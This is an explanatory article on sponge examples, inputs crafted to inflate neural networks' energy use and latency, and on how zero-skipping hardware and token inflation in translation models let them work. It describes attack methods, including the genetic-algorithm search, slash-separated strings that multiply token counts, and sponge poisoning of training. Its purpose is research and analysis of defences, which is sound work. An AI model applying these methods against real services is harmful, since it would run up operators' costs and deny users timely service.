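# Sponge examples and hardware-dependent energy attacks on neural networks

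## What a sponge example is and why a network's energy use depends on its input

A sponge example is an input crafted to maximise the energy or time a neural network takes to process it. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Sponge Examples* (2020), after finding that two inputs of the same size can make the same network use very different amounts of energy. The first version of the paper reported that sponge examples increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The 2021 revision lowered the headline figure to a factor of about 30 for language models, and reported an increase of only 1 to 3 per cent for image classifiers.

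The team compared inputs of the same size, meaning the same number of characters in a text or pixels in an image, and ruled out values that the input format does not allow. The energy gap is the difference between a model's average and worst-case energy use under those conditions. They looked for it on a server processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU), using the chips' built-in energy counters, and on a simulated ASIC, a chip designed for one kind of task, where they could only estimate the energy. Researchers in this field use "worst case" loosely. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that most studies search for bad inputs and report the worst they found, without proving that nothing worse exists. A measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the true one.

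### An attack on availability

Computer security traditionally protects a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The conference slides for *Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, use the US standards agency NIST's definition of availability, "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Until 2020 nearly all research on attacking neural networks concerned confidentiality or integrity. Adversarial examples, for instance, attack integrity. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security group, describes one in which a network reads a 30 mph sign as a 60. An availability attack makes a system slow, costly or unreachable, whether or not its answers are wrong. The victim might be a phone whose battery runs flat or a vehicle that gets its answer too late to brake. It might also be a cloud provider, since providers base their price per query on average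 efficiency, and a customer who sends only worst-case queries pays the same price.

Writers disagree on whether a sponge example must leave the network's answer unchanged. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) includes this condition in its description of the original attack, but the original paper does not. In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) trace the condition to a later attack on image classifiers by Krithivasan and co-authors, which added a term to keep the classification correct. The condition would make little sense for text, because one way to increase the energy a translation uses is to make the translation longer. An unchanged answer does matter for detection because, as Gu and colleagues note, an operator who monitors only accuracy may see nothing wrong while energy use rises.

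A sponge example also differs from a flood of requests. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists both under *Cost Harvesting* as ways of running up a victim's costs, and separates them by volume and complexity. The flood falls under *Excessive Queries*, which covers very large numbers of otherwise ordinary requests. Sponge examples fall under *Resource-Intensive Queries*, where a few inputs each demand a lot of computation. This category also includes very long prompts, which are not sponge examples because they fail the same-size condition. The closest equivalents in older software are inputs that push a search routine or a pattern matcher into its slowest case.

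A limit on the number of requests, the usual defense against a flood of them, therefore does not limit the work that each request causes. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that rate limits are not enough to protect a model. This is clearly true if the attacker already has a good sponge example, but a limit could still obstruct the search for one. The researchers' experiments on a commercial translation service took about 200,000 queries, and their threat model assumes that nobody restricts the rate.

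### Inside a forward pass

A neural network is a series of layers, each made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, or inference pass.

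The fixed function is very often ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which is max(0, x). It leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to exactly zero. If four units have sums of −2, 0.5, 3 and −0.1, their activations are 0, 0.5, 3 and 0. Activation density is the share of activations that are not zero, here one half, and activation sparsity is the share that are zero. Density varies between inputs because which sums are negative depends on the input.

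According to Shumailov and colleagues, the energy of a forward pass depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations the network performs and how often the chip reads from or writes to memory. A basic image classifier scales every picture to the same size and then performs the same multiplications whatever the picture shows. In theory, both numbers are therefore constant, and every picture should use the same amount of energy. Energy use differs between inputs when an input can increase the number of operations, or when the hardware skips some operations depending on the values involved.

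### More computation steps

Before a text reaches a language model, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed dictionary. An attacker can increase the number of tokens without making the text longer. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia", which a tokeniser using a common English dictionary splits into four tokens: ath, az, agor and aphobia. A single typing error, "Athazagoraphpbia", raises the count to seven. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, becomes 16 tokens, one for each character.

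Part of the gap for text therefore depends on how one measures input size. If the team had fixed the number of tokens instead of characters, the tokeniser would have contributed nothing to the gap. Fixing the number of characters is still the realistic choice for a service that limits or bills its users by the character.

The output adds a second source of work. A translation model writes one token per step, appends it to what it has already written, and runs again until it produces a special end-of-sequence token. The number of steps isn't fixed in advance, so an attacker who finds an input that delays this token can force many more passes through the network with the same number of input characters. In their slides, Shumailov and colleagues call this an unbounded loop, though a deployed service can limit the number of passes by setting a maximum output length.

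They write the cost of the loop in a translation model as growing with the product

l_in × e_in × l_out × e_out

where l_in and l_out are the numbers of tokens read and written, and e_in and e_out are the lengths of the lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent each token. They name all four as quantities an attacker can manipulate. Training ordinarily fixes the two embedding lengths, though, so what remains for the attacker is the token counts. If the input goes from 4 tokens to 16 and the output doubles, the product grows eightfold with no change in the length of the text. This is a rough guide and no more. Gu and colleagues separate the parts: comparing every token with every other takes work that grows with the square of the sequence length, while a model that stores its intermediate results pays a cost per step closer to proportional, and the number of steps simply adds up.

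None of this needs special hardware. More steps mean more work on a CPU, a GPU or an ASIC alike.

### Fewer zeros

An image classifier with a fixed input size has no such loop, but an attacker can change its activations. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can skip the multiplication, and often the memory transfer too, whenever an activation is zero. This is called zero-skipping. An image that pushes more of the sums above zero raises the activation density, so the chip can skip fewer operations.

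The attack removes the energy saving a chip gets from skipping zeros, without adding to the network's nominal list of operations. As Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain, energy use can therefore rise no further than the level at which the chip skips nothing, and a network whose activations are mostly non-zero already starts close to that level. The attack also works only on hardware that skips zeros. Standard GPU routines generally do not skip zeros scattered through the data, according to Gu and colleagues. This explains much of the gap between a factor of 30 for language and a few per cent for images.

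Other attacks exploit branching, the points where the input determines how much work a program does. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe two, DeepSloth and Phantom Sponges. DeepSloth lowers a network's confidence at its early exits so that it runs layers it would otherwise skip. Phantom Sponges fills an object detector's output with spurious boxes so that filtering overlapping boxes takes longer.

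### The power equation

Energy is power multiplied by time, and a chip draws power in two ways:

E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

Static power is what the circuit leaks merely by being switched on. Dynamic power is what it uses to switch its transistors:

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity ratio, the share of the circuit that is active, C is the circuit's capacitance, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Shumailov and colleagues find that someone who can only send inputs can influence α, t, f and the temperature T, which affects the leakage. Their attacks target α and t directly. Extra steps raise t by keeping the chip running longer. Fewer zeros raise α by keeping more of the circuit busy, and may also lengthen the run.

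Frequency and temperature respond only indirectly, through the chip's own power management. Heavy work warms the chip, and if it gets too hot, it throttles, lowering its frequency and voltage. This reduces power but makes the job take longer, and in the team's experiments total energy still rose. Their inputs sometimes pushed a GPU past its throttling point or crashed its drivers. The team left attacks that deliberately target heat or throttling for others to study.

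Across the text tasks, their GPU readings show that energy rose by a factor roughly 1.1 to 1.7 times as large as the factor for time. If only t had changed, the two factors would have been equal, so the average power must have risen too.

Experiments on matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a forward pass, isolate the activity term better. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, and varied only the values in them. Power changed by up to 38 per cent, while the run time for each number format stayed the same to within microseconds. They suspect that some values make more bits flip inside the chip, but had not confirmed this. Matrices with more zeros generally drew less power, even though the standard routine they used doesn't skip zeros. An input that reduces the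 number of zeros may therefore slightly increase energy use even on an ordinary GPU.

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had earlier found power differences of up to 67 per cent between matrices of fixed values and matrices of random ones on the same model of GPU. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the random case also ran about 4 per cent slower. Together, these differences mean that multiplying the random matrices used about 1.7 times as much energy. A sponge attack probably has much less room to raise energy use, because activations in a working network already vary a good deal.

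Absolute energy and time measurements also depend on the machine and its condition. Shumailov and colleagues report that energy and time differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similarly configured servers in some black-box runs.

### Three kinds of attacker

Shumailov and colleagues assume that the attacker can supply an input but cannot physically access or reprogram the hardware, and that a single processor handles one input at a time. Under these assumptions, they define three attackers, who differ in what they know and can observe.

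A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can calculate how much computation any candidate input will require. For images, the attacker can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel alters the activations. These searches use estimated operation counts or activations instead of measured energy, so a successful search does not by itself show that the input increases electricity use.

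The interactive black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can query it without limit and either time the replies or measure the energy use remotely. A user of an online translator is roughly in this position, but can measure only the response time. The attacker searches with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a pool of random inputs, keeps the tenth that take the most time or energy, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. In the team's tests, energy was a more consistent measure than time, which varies with the state of the hardware at that moment.

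The blind attacker cannot inspect the target model, measure anything or query the target beforehand. The attacker can only send inputs that used a lot of energy on another model and rely on them having a similar effect on the target. This worked on translation models, but with a fraction of the white-box attack's effect.

All three work on a finished model through its inputs. An attacker who has some control over training can also tamper with it so that the finished model uses more energy on ordinary inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack.

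## How chips save energy by skipping zeros, and how much of it an attacker can undo

Zero-skipping saves energy because many of a network's activations are zero when it processes ordinary images. Albericio, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *Cnvlutin*, ran 1,000 photographs through six image classifiers and counted the multiplications in which the activation was zero. They looked at the convolutional layers, in which small filters of weights slide across the image, because these layers perform most of the computation. On average, 44 per cent of the multiplications had a zero activation, with a range of 37 to 50 per cent across the networks.

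The share of zeros varied little between photographs, but their positions changed. No unit was zero for every photograph, and only 0.6 per cent of units were zero with 99 per cent probability. A designer therefore can't delete the idle units beforehand. The chip has to find the zeros as it runs, so the saving depends on the input, and someone who controls the input can reduce it.

### Skipping the multiplication

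Cnvlutin modifies an earlier accelerator, DaDianNao, whose multipliers sit in parallel lanes. In each clock cycle, every lane multiplies one activation by weights from several filters. The lanes move in lock-step, so a lane that holds a zero has to wait while the others multiply.

Albericio and colleagues illustrate the lost time with two lanes. One receives the activations 1, 0 and 3, and the other receives 0, 2 and 4. In lock-step, the lanes take three cycles because at least one of them has a nonzero value in every cycle. If each lane skips its own zeros, the first processes 1 and 3 while the second processes 2 and 4, and they finish in two cycles with the same result.

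Once the zeros are gone, however, an activation's place in the queue no longer shows which weight it belongs to. Cnvlutin therefore works as follows:

1. At the end of a layer, an encoder takes the new activations in groups of 16 and copies only the non-zero ones. It attaches a four-bit offset to each, which records the activation's original place in the group. The activations 1, 0, 0, 3 become the pairs (1, 0) and (3, 3).
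2. In the next layer, a dispatcher feeds each lane a new non-zero activation every cycle.
3. The lane uses the offset to look up the matching weights, multiplies, and sends the products to an adder.
4. A lane that finishes early waits until the others have finished with the current filter position.

In simulation, Cnvlutin had 1.37 times the throughput of DaDianNao on average, and between 1.24 and 1.55 times depending on the network. Skipping 44 per cent of all the work would in theory give a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8. The design falls short partly because it does not speed up the first layer, which takes 21 per cent of the original run time on average, and partly because lanes sometimes have to wait.

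An attacker who removed every zero could thus slow these networks down by a factor of about 1.37 on average, back to roughly DaDianNao's speed. If the extra nonzero activations all fall into one lane, the other 15 lanes have to wait for it, so an attacker could in principle cause a delay with relatively few of them.

Cnvlutin's energy saving is less clear. Albericio and colleagues report that energy multiplied by run time improves by a factor of 1.47, and energy multiplied by the square of run time by a factor of 2.01. Dividing out the 1.37-fold speed-up leaves an energy saving of only about 7 per cent. They also report that power is 7 per cent lower, but combined with the speed-up, that would reduce energy use by about a third. The figures are consistent only if the 7 per cent refers to energy, not power. Cinà and colleagues write in their paper on sponge poisoning that Cnvlutin halved energy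 use, which neither reading supports.

### Gating and compression

A chip can also save energy on a zero without saving any time. In a technique called gating, the circuit holds the multiplier's inputs still when an activation is zero. The multiplier's transistors then do not switch, but the cycle still passes. MIT's *Eyeriss*, a test chip with 168 processing elements, works this way. On a gated chip, an input with fewer zeros increases energy use but adds little or nothing to the run time, so an attacker who can only time the replies may see no effect.

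Eyeriss ran the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, at 35 images per second on 278 milliwatts, or about 8 millijoules per image. MIT describes this as 10 times more energy-efficient than mobile GPUs. Cinà and colleagues cite the tenfold figure as an example of what chips can gain from sparsity, but it reflects the whole design, including how the chip reuses data to avoid memory transfers, so an attack that removed the zeros would undo only part of the gain.

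The other saving is in memory traffic. *SCNN* (Parashar, Rhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that stores only the non-zero values, each with a count of the zeros before it. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2 becomes the values 5 and 2 with the counts 3 and 1. Each count takes four bits, so it can cover up to 15 zeros. The data stay compressed in memory and on their way to the multipliers, so the chip neither moves the zeros nor multiplies by them.

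SCNN skips zeros in the weights as well as the activations. According to Parashar and colleagues, 50 to 70 per cent of activations are typically zero, and developers can usually remove 20 to 80 per cent of a layer's weights by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero. The two savings multiply, so if 40 per cent of the weights and 40 per cent of the activations are non-zero, only 16 per cent of the multiplications remain. An input can change only the activations, so even an attacker who made every activation non-zero would raise the multiplications only from 16 to 40 per cent of the full number.

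Across three image classifiers, SCNN was 2.7 times as fast as a comparable design that processes every zero, and used 2.3 times less energy. Adding only gating and compressed memory traffic to that design cut its energy use by a factor of 2.0, so most of the energy savings came from these simpler measures, while full skipping mainly added speed. The team did not manufacture the chip, so these figures come from simulations and a circuit design for one processing element.

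### The simulator behind the estimates

For their experiments on images, Shumailov and colleagues did not measure a zero-skipping chip either. They wrote a simulator that counts the multiplications a network performs and the values it moves to and from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor. It then charges a fixed amount of energy for each:

- 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 32-bit value in DRAM
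- 3.7 picojoules for each floating-point multiplication.

The energy amounts come from Horowitz's published measurements for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old, so the absolute figures are out of date. The ratio between the energy of a memory access and that of a multiplication matters more for the attack. One memory access uses as much energy as 527 multiplications, so the estimates depend mainly on how often the simulated chip accesses memory.

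Shumailov and colleagues assume a "conservative memory flushing strategy", which probably means that their simulated chip sends more data to DRAM than a chip with large internal buffers would. SCNN, for example, has enough on-chip memory to hold all the compressed activations of two of the three networks its designers tested. On such a chip, each extra non-zero activation would use much less than 1,950 picojoules, as long as the activations still fit in that memory.

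The simulator also doesn't give accurate timings, and the team reports no run times from it. Its results can show that an input causes more counted work, but not that a vehicle would receive its answer late. The simulator's advantage is that the same image always produces the same reading, so a difference of 1 per cent is visible, whereas the team's GPU readings for images had a standard deviation of more than 15 per cent.

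Much of the later research on images uses this simulator or similar estimates. Cinà and colleagues also assume a chip that skips zeros, and design their attack to make more activations non-zero.

### A worked example

An invented layer shows how the estimate works. Suppose the layer has one million weights and one million activations, the chip reads each of them from DRAM once, and each activation takes part in 100 multiplications. The chip skips all multiplications by zero activations and compresses those zeros so well that moving them costs nothing. At activation density d, the energy in millijoules is

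E(d) = 1.95 + 1.95d + 0.37d

The terms stand for reading the weights, reading the activations and multiplying.

| Activation density | Reading weights (mJ) | Reading activations (mJ) | Multiplying (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 3.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.95 | 1.17 | 0.22 | 3.34 |
| 1.0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0.37 | 4.27 |

An attack that raises the density from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the number of non-zero activations by 20 per cent but energy use by only 7.5 per cent. Energy rises less mainly because the chip has to read the weights whatever the image shows. Even at full density, the layer uses only 37 per cent more energy than at a density of 0.5.

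Most of the increase comes from memory. If the same chip skipped multiplications but did not compress the activations, raising the density from 0.5 to 1 would increase energy use by only 4.5 per cent. The same image can therefore raise energy use by very different amounts on two chips that both skip zeros.

### The energy ratio and its ceiling

Shumailov and colleagues express the saving as an energy ratio, the estimated energy with zero-skipping divided by the energy without it. A ratio of 1 means skipping saves nothing. In the invented layer at a density of 0.5, the ratio is 3.11/4.27, or 0.73.

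The ratio also gives a ceiling for the attack. Without zero-skipping, the operation count is the same for every image, so the lower half of the fraction stays constant. The energy increase, meaning energy under attack divided by energy in the clean case, is then simply one ratio divided by the other:

energy increase = r_attack / r_clean

Since r_attack can't exceed 1 in the simulator, an attack can't multiply energy use by more than 1/r_clean. The same limit applies to a poisoned model with the clean model's architecture, because poisoning changes the weights but not the number of operations in the full calculation.

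For ordinary photographs, the seven networks that Shumailov and colleagues tested had ratios between 0.711 and 0.871. The most an attacker could increase energy use by undoing the savings therefore ranges from about 15 per cent for ResNet-18 to about 41 per cent for DenseNet-161.

For some networks, the true limit is lower still. Shumailov and colleagues used interval bound propagation to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could reach across all permitted pixel values. If both are zero, no image can activate the unit. In DenseNet-161, at most 81.1 per cent of the activations could ever be non-zero, compared with 75.1 per cent for ordinary photographs. Energy in the simulator rises almost linearly with density, so this lowers the ceiling from 41 per cent to roughly 10 per cent. An attacker may not be able to reach even that, because the calculation does not show that a single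 image could activate all the remaining units at once.

Low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect because it rounds very small activations to zero. The calculation assumes full floating-point precision, but many chips store activations in fewer bits. Albericio and colleagues deliberately set activations below a chosen threshold to zero, which raised Cnvlutin's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.52 with no loss of accuracy on their test images. An attack that produces many tiny activations would lose part of its effect on a chip with such a threshold.

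The formula can also set the ceiling too low, because it leaves out the energy used by the skipping hardware. SCNN needs extra circuits to track positions and route each product to the right sum. When Parashar and colleagues set every weight and activation to a non-zero value, SCNN ran at 79 per cent of the speed of the ordinary design and used notably more energy. It became more efficient than the ordinary design only once the densities of weights and activations had both fallen to about 83 per cent, and more efficient than the version with gating and compression only at 60 per cent.

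For a chip like SCNN, r_attack can therefore exceed 1. In its least favourable layer, SCNN used about 1.12 times the energy of the ordinary design. Parashar and colleagues attribute such results to input layers, where every activation is non-zero. An attacker who made nearly all activations in later layers non-zero could also make the chip use more energy than one that doesn't skip zeros, at least in a network with few pruned weights.

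### Processors that multiply by zero anyway

*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why GPUs have difficulty skipping scattered zeros. GPU threads run in lock-step, so a thread that meets a zero usually sits idle until the others finish. Non-zero values at irregular positions also need extra look-ups and scattered memory reads, while GPU memory works best with unbroken blocks of data. Special routines can recover some of the saving, but often much less than you would expect from the number of zeros.

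Some ASICs, such as Google's TPU, do not skip zeros. Cinà and colleagues list the TPU among accelerators for neural networks, but Shumailov and colleagues give TPUs as an example of hardware that does not exploit sparsity. On such a chip, an image with fewer zeros requires just as many operations as one with more.

| Hardware | What it does with a zero activation | Effect of fewer zeros on energy | Effect of fewer zeros on run time |
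|---|---|---|---|
| CPU or GPU with standard routines | Multiplies as usual | Small, through switching inside the circuits | None, unless the chip reaches a power or heat limit |
| TPU or other ASIC without zero-skipping | Multiplies as usual | Probably small, for the same reason | Probably none, with the same exception |
| ASIC with gating, such as Eyeriss | Holds the multiplier still | Increase | Little or none |
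| ASIC with full skipping, such as Cnvlutin or SCNN | Moves on to the next non-zero value | Increase | Increase |

Shumailov and colleagues compared a CPU with their ASIC simulator, using MobileNet, a classifier for phones. Sponge images used 1.5 per cent more energy on the CPU and over 7 per cent more on the simulated ASIC, but they do not say which images they used as the baseline. In their other simulator results for MobileNet, the strongest sponge images used 3 per cent more energy than ordinary photographs and 8 per cent more than random noise, so the 7 per cent may well be relative to noise. The GPU readings varied too much for any comparison.

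For text, the results were similar on all three platforms. The team's sponge texts for an English-to-German translation model raised energy use by a factor of 36 on the simulator, 41 on the GPU and 34 on the CPU.

### Power that varies with the data

A GPU's power draw varies with the values it multiplies, even when the number of operations is fixed. Bhalachandra and colleagues found that an A100 drew 159 watts more when multiplying random values than fixed ones. They attribute the difference to the dynamic energy a logic gate uses whenever one of its inputs changes from one cycle to the next. At 19.4 trillion operations per second, the extra 159 watts comes to about 8 picojoules per operation, which they treat as an upper limit for the arithmetic circuits.

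A run of zeros reduces this switching because it keeps a multiplier's inputs constant, but the order of the values matters too. Gregersen and colleagues found that adding zeros to matrices already sorted by value increased floating-point power, which peaked at 30 to 40 per cent zeros, probably because the scattered zeros interrupted runs of similar numbers. Larger average values reduced floating-point power, while a wider spread around the average made no significant difference.

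On a GPU, an attacker would therefore need to maximise the number of bits that flip rather than activation density. That number depends on the order in which the GPU handles the values, and Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its standard library. The attacker also has less control than Gregersen and colleagues, who chose the contents of both matrices. Someone who sends an image to a classifier can't change the weights and influences the activations only indirectly, so the difference of up to 38 per cent in their tests is a generous upper limit for a sponge image.

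Small effects would also be hard to confirm. When the cloud provider moved the experiment to another GPU of the same model, power readings sometimes shifted by up to 10 watts, about 3 per cent of the chip's 300-watt limit. The team therefore ran all its tests on one machine. The main trends held on two other data-centre GPUs, the V100 and the H100, but were weaker on an older workstation card.

Gregersen and colleagues saw no change in run time, but they had deliberately chosen the largest matrices that did not consistently make the A100 throttle. A GPU at its power limit behaves differently. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, studied large matrix multiplications that push a GPU to its cap, which is about 1,000 watts on Nvidia's B200. The GPU then lowers its clock frequency until average power matches the cap, and the run time becomes approximately

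t ≈ E / P_cap

where E is the energy of the calculation and P_cap is the power limit. In one test, the team's own routine took 0.6 per cent more clock cycles than the best routine in Nvidia's library. It used 5.6 per cent less energy, though, and ran 5.19 per cent faster.

Liu and colleagues changed the routine, not the data. If the equation also holds for differences caused by the data, an input that increased energy use by 5 per cent would take up to about 5 per cent longer on a GPU at its limit. The delay would probably be a little smaller, because a lower frequency allows a lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation. This could matter for a busy server that trains models or reads long prompts. A single small image is unlikely to bring a data-centre GPU near its limit.

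### Pruned weights are a separate matter

Nvidia's GPUs have a feature for skipping zeros in a model's weights. It requires a 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The developer prunes the model to fit this pattern before deployment, and the GPU stores only the remaining weights with a short index for each. Because the pattern is regular, every thread has the same amount of work, whereas scattered zeros can leave some threads with more work than others.

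The zeros in a 2:4 model are fixed in its weights, so a sponge image can't fill them in. The activations that meet the remaining weights go through the multipliers even if they are zero. Advertised "sparsity support" therefore doesn't show that a chip is vulnerable to this attack, which depends on whether the chip skips zeros in the activations.

### Chips that skip zero activations

The best-documented zero-skipping designs come from research. Cnvlutin and SCNN exist as simulations and circuit designs, and Eyeriss as a test chip. In 2026, Richter and colleagues still name SCNN and a later version of Eyeriss as examples for image networks. They name Intel's research chip Loihi 2 as the state of the art in event-driven hardware, which computes only when a non-zero signal arrives.

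Commercial hardware is harder to judge. Shumailov and colleagues mention a Xilinx compiler that deploys sparse models on the company's FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture, but "sparse" here may only mean that the models have pruned weights. Gu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that some accelerators and software routines exploit zero activations, and that the saving depends on both hardware and software. Even on a chip that can skip zeros, there is no saving for the attack to undo if the installed software uses a dense routine. The only reliable way to find out for a particular phone or camera is to measure how much energy it uses on inputs with different densities.

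### Whether language models have zeros to lose

The attack also works only on networks that produce zeros, and most current language models produce very few. According to Richter and colleagues, smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU have largely replaced ReLU because they make training more stable and improve results. SiLU multiplies each sum by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the sum becomes more negative. For the sums −2, 0.5, 3 and −0.1, ReLU gives two zeros, while SiLU gives about −0.24, 0.31, 2.86 and −0.05. With SiLU, the density is already 1, so an attacker can't raise it. Low-precision arithmetic may round a few small activations to zero.

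Such a model would gain little from a zero-skipping chip, and its energy ratio would be close to 1. The main way to increase a typical language model's energy use is therefore to lengthen its token sequences.

However, researchers are trying to bring the zeros back. Richter and colleagues cite work showing that developers can switch a language model back to ReLU with little loss of quality. One such method, TurboSparse, reaches more than 90 per cent zeros, but only at the input of one type of layer, so the share across the whole model is much lower. Richter and colleagues' own method places a threshold before every layer, learned during training, and sets any value closer to zero than that threshold to zero. In a language model with 370 million parameters, this removed up to 76 per cent of the multiplications with a negligible effect on performance.

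Skipping zeros can save more energy in language models than in image classifiers because a language model writes one token at a time. In a convolutional layer, the chip uses each weight at many positions in the image and has to read it even if some of the activations are zero. When a language model produces a single token, each weight is multiplied by only one activation. If that activation is zero, the chip can skip reading the weight from memory as well as the multiplication. In the ideal case, energy is proportional to density, so a model with a density of 0.25 has an energy ratio of 0.25 and a ceiling of 4.

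Richter and colleagues project that, on Loihi 2, the dense version of their model would use 5.4 times as much energy per token as the sparse version when writing text, and 3.5 times as much when reading a prompt. They calculated both figures from measurements of the dense version, not the sparse one. They did not test an attack. An input that activated every unit could raise the energy for writing a token by a factor of up to 5.4, compared with at most 1.4 for the image classifiers in the 2020 study, but such an input may not exist.

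## Sponge text against language and translation models

A language model does more computation when it reads or writes more tokens. Shumailov and colleagues exploited this with texts of 15 to 50 characters, which made models use up to about 30 times as much energy as ordinary texts of the same length did. Most of the largest increases occurred in translation models, whose output can be much longer than their input.

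### How a short text becomes many tokens

A tokeniser usually turns a common word into a single token. It splits an unknown word into fragments, which are shorter the less the word resembles anything in its dictionary. The typing error in "Athazagoraphpbia" adds three tokens because it breaks the fragment "aphobia" into "aph", "p", "bi" and "a".

Earlier systems replaced every unknown word with one "unknown" token, so a typing error could not add tokens. Later systems split rare words into fragments, which improved the models but also made the amount of computation a text requires depend on its spelling.

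Slashes have a stronger effect. The team's software separates punctuation from words before the tokeniser searches its dictionary, so a slash after every letter probably prevents matches longer than one character, making each character a separate token.

With ordinary letters and punctuation, a text can't have more tokens than characters. The correctly spelt word has four characters per token, so an attacker could at most quadruple its token count. A 30-fold energy increase must have another cause.

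### The translation loop

In a translation model, that cause is the output. The paper's pseudocode breaks a translation into the steps below, where l is a number of tokens and e is the length of an embedding.

| Step | What the program does | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokenise | Splits the input text into tokens | l_in |
| 2. Encode the input | Turns the input tokens into embeddings | e_in |
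| 3. Encode the output | Turns the latest output token into an embedding | e_out |
| 4. Run the model | Combines the input with everything written so far | e_in × e_out |
| 5. Decode | Chooses the next output token and adds it to the output | e_out |
| 6. Detokenise | Joins the output tokens into text | l_out |

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every output token, while the other steps happen only once.

Each pass also takes slightly more computation as the output grows, because the model compares each new token with every input token and every token it has already written. Suppose an ordinary text has 4 input tokens and 5 output tokens. The model makes 5 × 4 comparisons with the input and 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 with earlier output, for a total of 30. A sponge text with 15 input tokens and 200 output tokens requires 3,000 comparisons with the input and 19,900 with earlier output, for a total of 22,900.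 The sponge text therefore needs 40 times as many passes but about 760 times as many comparisons.

Shumailov and colleagues describe the resulting growth in energy as quadratic, which is probably too steep for short texts. Each pass must read the model's weights and multiply by them, however few tokens came before, and this fixed work takes more energy than a few hundred comparisons with earlier tokens. The number of passes is therefore the better guide to energy use until sequences become very long.

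### The search for costly texts

An attacker can't adjust text gradually, as one can the brightness of a pixel, because there is nothing halfway between two letters. The team therefore used the genetic algorithm, which needs only a fitness score for each candidate. The score is the estimated number of operations for a white-box attacker and the measured time or energy for a black-box one. After each round, the top 10 per cent of strings survive. The algorithm makes new strings by joining the left half of one survivor to the right half of another, sometimes swapping the two halves, and then randomly changing parts of the result.

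The team added the swap after watching the search run. The algorithm had soon begun to insert slashes between letters, but joining two halves could break this pattern. For example, the halves "/a/b" and "z/w/" give "/a/bz/w/", in which the tokeniser may treat "bz" as one token. The opposite order gives "z/w//a/b", where no two letters are adjacent. Swapping improved the results slightly.

The algorithm keeps the strings that take the most energy or time to process. For a translation model, these tend to be strings with long translations, even though nothing in the procedure refers to the end-of-sequence token.

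For their main results, the team used a pool of 1,000 strings and 1,000 rounds, or up to a million evaluations per task. A much smaller search would have been enough, because results for almost all the text lengths they tried levelled off within 100 rounds, and increasing the pool from 100 to 900 strings helped only marginally.

The attack doesn't require access to the model's internals either. The team attacked an English-to-French translator with 15-character texts, using only GPU time or only GPU energy as the score. Both searches found texts that took increasing amounts of time or energy to translate, and texts from the time-based search also raised the estimated energy use on the simulated ASIC. A user who can only time the replies can therefore still increase energy use.

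A white-box attacker could probably do better than the genetic algorithm. Shumailov and colleagues point out that someone who knows the dictionary can design the worst input and output token sequences directly. They didn't do this themselves, so their figures aren't the maximum for these models.

### Results with full access to the model

The team tested RoBERTa, a language-understanding model, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). It also tested translation models built for WMT, an annual translation competition. The table gives resource use relative to natural text of the same length. The GPU figures are measurements from a GeForce 1080 Ti, and the ASIC figures are simulator estimates.

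| Task | Characters | Random text, GPU energy | Sponge text, GPU energy | Sponge text, GPU time | Sponge text, ASIC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| CoLA | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 | 1.53 |
| MNLI | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| WSC | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 | 4.81 |
| WSC | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 | 14.22 |
| English to French (WMT14) | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 | 4.74 |
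| English to German (WMT16) | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 | 30.83 |
| English to German (WMT18) | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 | 30.55 |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 | 25.26 |

On CoLA and MNLI, the model returns a single label, so sponge text cannot lengthen the output, and token inflation by itself achieves little. At 15 characters, sponge text for CoLA used 11 per cent more energy but took 8 per cent less time. Differences this small mean little, since the team warns that such short runs are hard to measure accurately on a GPU.

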